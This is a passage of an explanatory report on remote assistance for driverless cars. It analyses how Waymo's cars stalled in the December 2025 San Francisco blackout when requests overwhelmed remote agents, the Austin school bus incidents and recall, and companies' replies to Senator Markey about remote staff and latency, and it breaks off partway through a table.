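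People also need time to pick up a request. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), 34 engineers and technicians in Germany, aged 23 to 31, worked at a desk with seven screens and handled three simulated problems: a puddle whose reflections confused the software, a parked vehicle blocking the lane, and a closed road. On average they took 6 to 7.5 seconds to accept a request, at least twice Cruise's three seconds. Cruise's staff were trained and did the job all day, so they may well have been faster.

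In some trials, the participants also had to listen to a series of digits and say whether each matched an earlier one. They took no longer to accept requests while doing this, though practice may have hidden an effect because everyone did the trials without digits first. They took nearly seven seconds longer to solve the problem with the harder version of the digit task than with the easier one.

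Giving one person several cars at once doesn't help much either. *Introducing ROADS* describes an experiment in which 23 participants guided one to four simulated cars through roadworks, with all requests arriving together and 120 seconds to resolve them. Pilot tests had shown that four cars was highly demanding. Participants could handle several requests at once, but they performed worse. They preferred choosing among paths that the system proposed, which took as few as three inputs per car. They resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw the path by hand, which took at least ten inputs per car at the standard zoom. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* assigns each remote operator one vehicle at a time, and cites the argument that nobody can support one vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at once.

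Erlang C assumes that session length stays the same however busy the assistants are. If pressure added seven seconds to each 45-second session, the share of requests that wait in the 400-car fleet with 24 assistants would rise from 0.16 to about 0.9 percent, which few passengers would notice. In the fleet with 20 assistants, it would rise from 26 to about 65 percent, and the average wait for the cars that have to wait would go from 11 to 34 seconds. The extra waiting would put more pressure on the assistants and might slow them further.

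## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes also sent a remote agent a request to confirm that the car could go, and the car stayed stopped until an agent answered. By early evening, too many requests were arriving at once for the agents to keep up. Cruise had blamed the wireless network when its cars stalled in August 2023, but Waymo's cars could still reach the agents.

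### From noon to midnight

Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in its January filing that some signals were dark as early as noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. But firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 PM had to move a Waymo car that was in the way so that other crews could get in, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). SFMTA, the city's transport agency, filed the comments on behalf of itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

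At about 3 PM Waymo began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. An hour later its press office told the San Francisco Chronicle that the service was still running, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), reprinted from the Chronicle.

The surge in confirmation requests began at about 5 PM, five hours after the first signals failed. Waymo has not fully explained the delay. The sun sets at about that time in late December, which may have lowered the confidence of the cars' perception systems, and evening traffic was building. Agents took longer than usual to answer, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections.

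At 5:14 PM the city sent out an ambulance, which came upon a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 PM firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocked one of the units. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile Mayor Daniel Lurie, who was at the emergency management department, texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the same car.

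Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM, but the city received the most reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 PM. Suspending service stops new trips, but the cars already out still have to cross dark intersections to return, and each may send a confirmation request at every one. Waymo therefore directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back in waves. At 8:24 PM Mawakana texted Lurie that all the locations he had reported were clear. Lurie had to ask whether the cars were off the roads completely.

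Tow truck operators spent hours removing Waymo cars before the service resumed on Sunday afternoon, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo kept its cars out of areas still without power.

### 1,593 stoppages, at most 829 cars

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which the company published three days later. In its January filing, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 PM and had 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more.

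Only 829 robotaxis entered the area, and they stalled more than 1,500 times, an average of almost two stoppages per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) mistakenly counts each stoppage as a separate car in its summary of a city hearing, which says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. A Waymo spokesperson gave The Voice of San Francisco the same explanation. Some cars probably stopped five or six times and others not at all.

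More than 96 percent of the stoppages ended with the car driving on under its own control, though some of these cars had to wait for an agent's answer first. People had to retrieve the other cars. SFCTA puts these retrievals at 63 or more, which fits Waymo's percentage (63 is just under 4 percent of 1,593). Some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way of traffic.

The stoppage count only roughly indicates how many cars were waiting for an agent. It includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers, as Waymo points out, and it omits waits shorter than two minutes. Requests per minute and agents' response times would measure the overload much better, but Waymo has published neither.

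SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. In seven, a stuck Waymo car blocked a city bus or tram, one of which ran 41 minutes late. First responders moved cars in at least four incidents, but Waymo knew of only two such cases. SFMTA believes its count is too low because staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

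Between about 3 and 8 PM, the city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the dispatcher waited that whole time before reaching anyone, but SFMTA's filing says only that most of the call was on hold. The other 30 calls averaged about three and a half minutes, which is still a long time for a dispatcher on a night with 40 percent more 911 calls than usual.

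### How a queue of 200 cars forms

Cars wait in a queue when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. As a hypothetical example, if 800 cars in the blacked-out area each asked for confirmation after every 15 minutes of driving, they would make about 53 requests a minute. Twenty available agents, taking 30 seconds per answer, could clear 40 requests a minute, so the queue would at first grow by about 13 cars a minute.

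The queue stops growing because cars waiting for an answer don't reach new dark signals, so fewer requests arrive as more cars stall. It levels off when 600 cars are still moving, because together they send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the remote assistants can answer. The other 200 cars are stopped, each waiting about five minutes.

If *N* is the number of cars, *T* the minutes of driving between requests, and *μ* the number of requests the agents can clear in a minute, then

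$$\text{stalled cars} = N - \mu T = 800 - 40 \times 15 = 200$$

The formula applies only when the cars would send more than *μ* requests a minute if none were stalled. The queue builds quickly. In this example, about 135 cars are stalled 15 minutes after all the agents become busy, and about 175 after half an hour.

| | Requests per minute if no car is stalled | Most the agents can clear per minute | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
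|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 53 | 40 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Answers take 40 seconds instead of 30 | 53 | 30 | 350 | 12 minutes |
| 30 agents instead of 20 | 53 | 60 | about 30 | just over 30 seconds |
| Each car asks half as often | 27 | 40 | about 13 | about 30 seconds |

If agents took ten seconds longer per answer, another 150 cars would stall. An agent trying to make sense of a dark, crowded intersection on a video feed might easily need the extra time. If each car asked for help a quarter less often, the agents could just about keep up. If each asked half as often, the agents would be idle a third of the time and there would be no queue.

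The example is probably more severe than the real evening. It would have produced about 2,000 stoppages of two minutes or more between 5 PM and 5:55 PM alone, while Waymo recorded 1,593 from all causes in eleven hours. The most likely reason is that far fewer than 800 cars were in the area at once, since 829 passed through it over the whole period.

It is also odd that the agents fell behind. Two months later, Waymo reported about 70 agents. If that many had all been free and had taken 30 seconds per request, they would have fallen behind only if each of the 800 cars had asked for help every six minutes or so. The cars may have asked that often, since a car in a dense grid of dark signals meets a new one every minute or two. Otherwise, the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or many of the agents were busy with cars in other cities or not certified for this type of request.

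Waymo's shared pool of agents should have helped, because those who normally handle Phoenix or Los Angeles could answer requests from San Francisco. But a shared queue can also spread delays to other cities. Unless Waymo gave those cities priority, a car at confusing roadworks in Phoenix would have waited behind a line of cars in San Francisco. Waymo has not said whether this happened.

### A rule that had worked in smaller outages

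Waymo wrote its confirmation rule when it had far fewer cars. At a January hearing (CPUC, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026), its lawyer Jack Stoddard said that the company had designed the rule to err on the side of asking for confirmation, and that the rule had worked in earlier, smaller outages.

On a normal day the rule causes almost no delay. If one signal fails, a few cars reach it over the next hour, and each waits a few seconds for an agent who is free. That wait lets a person check the car's reading of an intersection where a mistake could be serious.

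In a blackout, the number of requests depends on the number of dark signals multiplied by the number of cars that pass each one. If a city's fleet grows tenfold and the next outage covers ten times as many signals, the cars will send about a hundred times as many requests. A company that hires agents in proportion to its fleet will have only ten times as many agents, and fewer if it takes advantage of a larger pool needing fewer agents per car.

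The earlier outages did not reveal the problem because waits stay short until requests approach the agents' capacity. At half of capacity, the rule appears to work as well as it does on a quiet day. Waymo could have found the limit by simulating a large outage with its actual staffing, which takes only simple arithmetic.

The requests were also nearly identical. The company already knew the power was out, but nobody could confirm this for all the cars at once, so agents looked at each car's intersection and confirmed the outage for one car at a time.

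Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, also suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when staff can't keep up. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that a bad system can cause longer delays than the staff shortage would by itself. Smith noticed in the pictures that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car that can't move because another Waymo is stuck in front of it. By the time the front car leaves, the scene has changed, and the car behind may have to ask again.

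Smith, who wrote part of his analysis before Waymo explained what had happened, also considered that the wireless network might have failed or that the cars might have rejected every suggestion the agents made. Waymo's account of a backlog makes a complete network failure unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that some cars rejected the suggestions they received.

### When stopping is not safe

When a single driverless car is unsure on a quiet street, stopping is usually the safest choice, because a stopped car can't run anyone over and other drivers can go around it. The blackout showed how much the safety of stopping depends on where the car stops, how many others have stopped, and who needs the road. In a 24-hour period that included the night of the blackout, the fire department received 801 calls, compared with a daily average of 507.

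Smith has argued for four years that SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a lower limit, because it can include a stop in a traffic lane. He thinks a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for a remote assistant in a way a human driver would not. Reclassifying such cars would matter for staffing, since a shared pool of agents only works for cars that are safe while they wait.

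Waymo could reasonably answer that a car that crosses a dark intersection by mistake may kill somebody, while a car that waits mostly causes delay. That is true of most of the 1,593 stoppages, but the argument is harder to make in the case of the ambulance, though the city does not report any harm to the patient.

The usual remedy for a stuck robotaxi is to phone the company or have a firefighter drive it, but both options were in short supply during the blackout. Waymo told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests for remote assistance had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the backup failed at the same time as remote assistance. The hotline had also struggled before. SFMTA describes an emergency on 8 June 2025 in which dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in all, and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

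Firefighters can drive a Waymo car away because it has a steering wheel. Zoox's car has no human controls. In earlier comments to the commission, SFMTA warned that police and firefighters can move such cars only by towing them, which could make a mass stall much worse. Tesla's California ride service still had a driver in each car, and the company told the January hearing that the service had kept running through the outage. Each driver helps only one car, but hundreds of drivers can respond to dark signals at the same time.

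### What Waymo changed

By 30 January Waymo had set up an internal alert for spikes in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Marking a region gives the cars there the reason the signals are dark. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the supervisors on 2 March that these cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

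The region marker is probably the most useful of the changes. In the example with 800 cars, halving requests removes the queue, and the marker should cut requests about dark signals by much more than half. It also costs less than keeping ten more agents on every shift for an event that may happen once a year. The alert matters too, because somebody has to notice the blackout and mark the region before the queue builds. On 20 December, 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the suspension, and in the example most of the damage occurs in the first 30 minutes.

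The marker also removes a human check when streets are dark and crowded. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often agents refused requests to proceed. If they approved nearly every request, the check added little except delay. If they refused one in 50, they would have stopped well over a hundred crossings in a night with 7,000 dark signals, assuming every car had asked. Waymo has not published how often agents refused. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without confirmation, and that people will have to trust robots in emergencies at some point.

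Waymo also told the supervisors that it had created a triage system and given its hotline dispatchers more training. Triage should help with the cars that Smith saw blocking one another, as long as it ranks cars by what they obstruct, so that a car in front of a fire station does not wait behind twenty cars on side streets. But it reduces the total waiting time only if the cars freed first let others move.

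None of these measures adds agents. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity, how long its cars had blocked traffic, or what its ratio of remote staff to cars was. Its letter to Senator Markey two weeks earlier had given the number of remote staff and the number of cars. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, concluded that Waymo needed a larger staff and a way to expand it quickly in an emergency. The supervisors also heard about the possibility of paying workers from companies like DoorDash to help stalled cars on the street.

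Missy Cummings similarly told Reuters that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, carried by Insurance Journal). The difficulty is keeping enough trained people available. In the example, ten extra agents would have been enough, but only if they could log in within minutes and already held the right certificate. Companies could certify team leads, trainers and engineers for this kind of request and call on them when the alert goes off. Waymo says it has more than 100 experts on call for major incidents, but doesn't say whether any of them can respond to a car's request for help.

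Philip Koopman told Fortune that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems. He is right about the timing, because Waymo knew by 3 PM that the outage had reached its own buildings, and two hours of warning would have been enough for nearly every trip to finish. Waymo says that it wanted riders to reach their destinations and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, but it could still have refused new trips in the blacked-out area.

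Koopman's distinction between management and software is less convincing. The rule that made the cars ask remote agents for help was part of the software, and Waymo fixed it with a software update. The failure came from combining that cautious rule with a staffing level that made sense only if few cars needed help at once. Either could have looked fine to the people responsible for it.

### What the state commission did with it

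On 9 January, California's commission asked Waymo about the blackout. Administrative Law Judge Robert Mason asked how many cars had stopped, and Stoddard answered that the number was a trade secret. He argued that a competitor could combine it with a map of the dark signals to work out how intensively Waymo uses its fleet. Mason asked whether even the raw number was confidential, and Stoddard said yes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that a few people in the audience chuckled at the answer.

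Three weeks later Waymo published the number anyway, in its January filing. There it also argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its rulemaking. The city replied in February that the commission should require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, test those plans in exercises with local agencies, and reject the claim that stoppage data are confidential. The city still doesn't know where the 1,593 stoppages happened or how long they lasted.

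CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed on 4 September, contains nine findings of fact, none of which concerns the stalls during the blackout. It covers exemptions, airports, new types of vehicle, the reinstatement of suspended permits and the disclosure of operating areas, but not emergency planning. The proceeding remains open, so the commission could still address the blackout.

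Koopman and Cummings both told Reuters that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle a large-scale failure. Koopman gave the example of an earthquake. It would probably knock out traffic signals, block streets and damage the wireless network at the same time, so a car might need help with an unusual situation on every block and be unable to contact remote staff. Marking a region as blacked out would address only the signal failures.

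### Independence Day 2026

San Francisco had another mass stall on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars clogged the streets, and Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary asking for statewide standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He attributed much of the disruption to Waymo's cars and cited reports that the manual overrides, which let police and firefighters take control of a car, did not work as designed. In December those overrides had been the last resort when nobody answered the hotline.

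Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on lessons learned. It is unclear how many of the cars were waiting for an agent that night, so crowds and closed streets may have contributed more to the stall than staffing did. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis away from big events might work for a while but not permanently, because people such as night-shift janitors and emergency room staff would come to depend on them.

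In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Flooding can strand cars even when traffic signals are working, and information about power outages does not help a car measure water depth.

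## School buses in Austin: a wrong answer and questions never asked

In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars waited too long for answers. About three weeks later, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it illegally after a remote agent gave a wrong answer to its query. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining this incident and similar ones in Austin as case HWY26FH007. The early facts come from its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), released on 3 March.

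### One question on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 AM, the westbound bus had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended on the driver's side. East Oltorf Street has no median, so drivers in both directions had to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

The empty Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed on the Waymo's right, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

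The NTSB gives the order of events but no times in seconds, so it isn't clear how long the agent looked or whether they rewound the video. A Reuters story in The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), suggests that the Waymo requested help because it detected other cars passing. If so, drivers who broke the law made the software less confident in a correct decision.

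The two explanations Markey's office raised for the agent's wrong answer, a foreign driver's license and a slow connection, are both unlikely. The agent worked at one of Waymo's American centers, and the bus's signals were on from before the Waymo stopped until after it had passed, so even an image several seconds old should have shown them.

Other explanations fit the facts better, though NTSB has not endorsed any. The three cars that passed in the lane between the bus and the Waymo may have hidden the stop arms when the agent needed to see them. An agent who saw car after car drive by may also have concluded that the bus was not loading. The wording of the question may have contributed too, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and a "No" to either releases the car. An agent who fails to notice the signals gives the same answer as one who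 has checked that they are off. Waymo could instead ask the agent to confirm that the arms have folded and the lights are off, so that an agent who had not seen the signals would leave the car where it was.

The agent had presumably passed Waymo's test for this type of request. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Why the car did not reject the answer

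The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies gave assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the assurances differed. Zoox ruled out acting on unsafe guidance, while Waymo wrote only that its software "can also reject" suggestions if it deems that appropriate. The Austin incident is consistent with Waymo's statement, which leaves open when the software will reject a suggestion.

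An onboard check can catch a path drawn through a cyclist or a parked van because the sensors detect the obstacle regardless of what the agent believes. When the agent answers "No" to a question about what a scene means, the car has no path to check. With the school bus, the car could only compare the answer with its own uncertain view, as it would with a traffic signal it cannot read.

A calculation shows why a sensible program would accept the answer. Suppose the software estimates a 60 percent chance that the signals are on, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and agents answer this question correctly 99 percent of the time, whether the signals are on or off. After a "No", the odds that the signals are on fall to 1.5 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.015 to 1, which is a probability of about 1.5 percent.

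$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1 - r}{r} = 1.5 \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.015$$

The software now estimates the chance that the signals are on at about 1.5 percent. For the estimate to have stayed above 50 percent, it would have had to be more than 99 percent beforehand, and at that level the car would have had no reason to ask. The more reliable the agents are in general, the less able the car is to catch their occasional mistakes.

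The car could still guard against a wrong answer by weighing how bad each error would be. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly for one that isn't loading, a 1.5 percent chance that the bus is loading is too high, and the car should wait and ask a second agent. A second, independent "No" would bring the chance down to about 0.015 percent, low enough to go. This would double the staff time for one type of question, which is probably a small part of the workload. It would help less if both agents saw the same blocked view from the same camera, because they might make the same mistake.

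Waymo's collision avoidance was presumably still working as the car passed the bus, and would have braked for a child in plain view. But the law requires drivers to stop because a child may step out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a laser sensor can see them.

### Nineteen incidents by November, and more after the fix

The Austin incident was one of many. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 because of a single media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* describes that report, which concerned a Waymo in Atlanta that passed a school bus on 22 September. The car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and turned left around it.

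By 20 November the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents since the start of the school year. Five of them happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, the district wrote in a letter that day, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database. In one case, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. By early January the district had counted about two dozen incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Another followed on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. Atlanta's schools recorded six incidents.

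Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a conflict between stopping for school buses and staying out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off because its software determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Kris Hafezizadeh, the Austin district's head of transportation, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign.

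Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The formal recall followed on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from 14 November. The district's longer list may include incidents that never led to a citation or that had another cause.

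The recall could not have prevented the January mistake, because the car had stopped and asked, and the agent was wrong.

NTSB describes a request for help only in the 12 January incident. For the others, including another Austin incident on 14 January, neither NTSB nor Waymo has said publicly whether the car asked for help. Waymo's recall report doesn't mention remote assistance. It describes a fault in which the software decides without outside help, so many of these cars probably never sent a request, but that is an inference. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the time at which each car without a human supervisor requested help and for video of any remote assistance involved. It also asked how the software or an agent decides that a car may pass a stopped school bus.

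If the cars didn't request help, their software was probably not uncertain about the thing that mattered. Software that classifies the car as blocking a bus may have detected the flashing lights correctly. A rule that triggers a request when the software is uncertain about the lights would then have no effect, however many agents were available.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Opening an inquiry of this kind is not a finding that the fix failed. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The public counts make this surprising. At least 14 of Austin's first 19 incidents came before the update was complete, and press reports describe about ten since then. NHTSA may be counting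 incidents that Waymo reported privately, but outsiders can't check because the agency keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

### Two error rates, one of them hard to see

A car that must request remote help when it needs it may misread a scene and carry on without asking, or it may ask and get a wrong answer. A company can change the balance between these errors by adjusting how unsure a car must be before it asks.

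Suppose a fleet of 400 cars encounters three kinds of scene every hour. In 480 scenes the software has very low confidence, and its best guess would be wrong one time in 10. In another 480 its confidence is slightly low, and the guess would be wrong one time in 50. In 20,000 scenes its confidence is high, and the guess would be wrong one time in 10,000. Remote assistants give one wrong answer in 200, and each session takes 45 seconds. As before, no more than about 10 percent of requests are allowed to wait.

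| Per hour | Cars ask when slightly or very unsure | Cars ask only when very unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 960 | 480 |
| Assistants needed on duty | 18 | 10 |
| Wrong answers from assistants | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Mistakes made without asking | 2 | 11.6 |
| All mistakes | 6.8 | 14 |

Halving the requests reduces the staff needed on every shift by eight assistants but doubles the number of mistakes. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, such as stopping for an empty bag, but some would involve school buses. Each of those eight assistants would prevent about one mistake an hour.

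The change would look like progress in the company's own records, because requests per mile and wrong answers would both fall by half, while the mistakes that replaced those wrong answers would leave no request to review. Waymo says its cars send fewer requests per mile than they used to, which could mean that the software has improved or that it requests help less readily. Only the rate of mistakes the cars make without requesting help would show which explanation is right.

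Wrong answers are fairly easy to count. If one in 200 is wrong, a supervisor who reviews 600 past answers will find about three. To find one mistake among the scenes where the software was confident, someone in the example would have to review about 10,000 of them.

Outside observers can be a better source. The Austin district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, and they record every vehicle that passes illegally. Waymo found the first known case, on 22 September, through its own monitoring, but much of the public record comes from the district. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents around its buses. That might be because Waymo's cars behave better there, or because fewer buses have cameras.

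Sending more requests is safer only if the assistants are wrong less often than the software on the same kind of scene. If tired assistants in the example were wrong once in 50 answers on the scenes where the software is slightly unsure, asking them would prevent no mistakes and would cost eight salaries per shift. On East Oltorf Street, the car had already done the right thing before it asked, although it might have set off anyway without an answer.

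### What Waymo's safety figures measure

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road around schools at pickup and drop-off times until it had solved the problem. Four days later Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it had complied. The district told Reuters that Waymo refused, according to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes" involving pedestrians than human drivers. Peña, the company's safety chief, said in January that none of the school bus incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

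The first figure covers all of Waymo's driving, almost none of which takes place next to a loading school bus. It is good evidence that the cars rarely hit people, but it doesn't measure how often they pass a bus illegally, because the crash count leaves out illegal passes in which no one is hit.

The absence of collisions in these incidents is weak evidence of safety. With about 30 known incidents in Austin and Atlanta, the usual statistical limit (three divided by the number of trials) allows a true collision risk of up to 10 percent per incident. Ordinary drivers would also be expected to make 30 such passes without a crash, because human drivers almost never hit anyone when they pass a school bus. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so if even one in 100 hit a child, the city would have about 70 such crashes a year.

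A fair comparison would divide illegal passes by encounters with loading buses, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Peña said Waymo's cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. At 2,000 a week, 30 passes in 20 weeks would be about one in 1,300 encounters. No matching figure exists for human drivers, because the cameras count those who pass but not those who stop. Waymo's rate could well be lower, given that five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include the numbers.

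Waymo made another comparison after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January. It told Education Week that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, considerably faster than its car did. That comparison measures how well a car brakes once somebody is in front of it. It doesn't measure whether a car stops for a school bus, which would avoid the need to brake for a child.

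None of these figures separates drives where the car asked for help from drives where it didn't, so they can't show whether remote assistance made the cars safer around buses. Waymo could find out by comparing the two groups in its logs.

In response to the November inquiry, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo's statement is compatible with NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents happened between mid-November and March. But a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it, and the months since March include summer vacation, when few school buses run.

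## What lawmakers and regulators require of remote staff

Neither the federal government nor California, which has the most detailed state rules, limits how many driverless cars one remote assistant may serve. A 2026 California bill at first required one remote worker for every three cars, but the ratio was removed before the bill became law. Lawmakers debated the ratio without knowing how often the cars signal for help, because the companies would not tell them.

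### What the companies withheld

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) sent questions on 3 February to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. When it published its findings on 31 March, none of the seven companies had said how often its cars use remote assistance.

The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing the figure. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies", and Interiano offered a private briefing on anything more sensitive. Tesla skipped the question and mentioned trade secrets at the end of its letter. Nuro, which develops self-driving software, warned that a detailed public reply could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or disclose proprietary information. May Mobility, which supplies driverless vehicles to transit agencies, said the figure would help competitors and "could be misleading" because companies count sessions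 differently.

The security argument is stronger for Markey's questions about encryption and how staff log in, because an attacker could use the answers. Knowing that a car requests help every 20 miles would not help anyone break into it.

Competition is a more serious concern, because a rival could learn something about the quality of a company's software. But California for years required companies to report a similar number, their disengagements, and they still drove more than nine million test miles there in the year to November 2025.

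May Mobility's point about comparison is the strongest, and Markey's letter contains an example of the problem. In 2021 an anonymous former Waymo remote operator reportedly said he had to "disengage" the software and intervene about 30 times a day, but Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for 2020. Markey's office calls the discrepancy unexplained. The operator and the company were probably counting different events. This is a reason for a regulator to require every company to use one definition, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing.

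In its letter, Waymo objects to sharing the data in a document that might become public "without legal assurance of proper protections". A regulator can give that assurance. Under the 2025 exemption, NHTSA collected monthly reports from Zoox of every unplanned remote input, so companies can evidently report such data, although the public cannot check it.

### Latency is only part of the wait

Most companies did answer Markey's question about latency, at least in part:

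| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American centers | 150 ms | not given |
| Waymo, Philippine centers | 250 ms | not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to the car | not given |
| Zoox | not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given | not given |

Markey's office concludes that latency ranges from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold. The companies' ranking may change if latency is measured over the full exchange. Motional has the slowest single figure, probably because the car has to send video while the assistant returns only a short instruction, but its full exchange takes 380 milliseconds. If Nuro's latency is the same in both directions, its exchange takes 400 milliseconds, and Waymo's with the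 Philippines takes 500.

None of these figures includes the time a car waits for a free assistant, which Markey had also asked about. That wait grew during the San Francisco blackout, though network delay may have been no worse than usual.

### Tesla's last resort and Motional's 6 percent

Most of the time Tesla's staff work much as Waymo's do. Steakley writes that they watch a queue of help requests from cars or their riders and connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them. An assistant can then change the car's path or destination, move it a short distance forward or back, or reboot its systems.

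Tesla's remote staff can drive a car directly, at up to 10 mph, only after everything else has failed. The system first checks the connection and the car's condition, and the car's software has to grant access. Tesla allows this so that a badly placed car can be moved without waiting for a firefighter or a Tesla employee to arrive, which would have been useful in the San Francisco blackout.

Remote driving also makes latency matter more. At 10 mph, a car covers about four feet in 300 milliseconds, a delay that some researchers consider dangerous for remote driving. Neither Tesla nor Aurora gave Markey a latency figure, but Aurora's remote staff cannot drive its trucks.

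Motional, by contrast, offered a number that sounds like an answer to Markey's question about frequency, the fall in stationary obstacles from about 90 to 6 percent of its remote interactions. But the total could have moved in either direction while that share fell. The table uses invented numbers of interactions per 1,000 miles:

| | Obstacles | Everything else | Total | Obstacles' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
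| 2022 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
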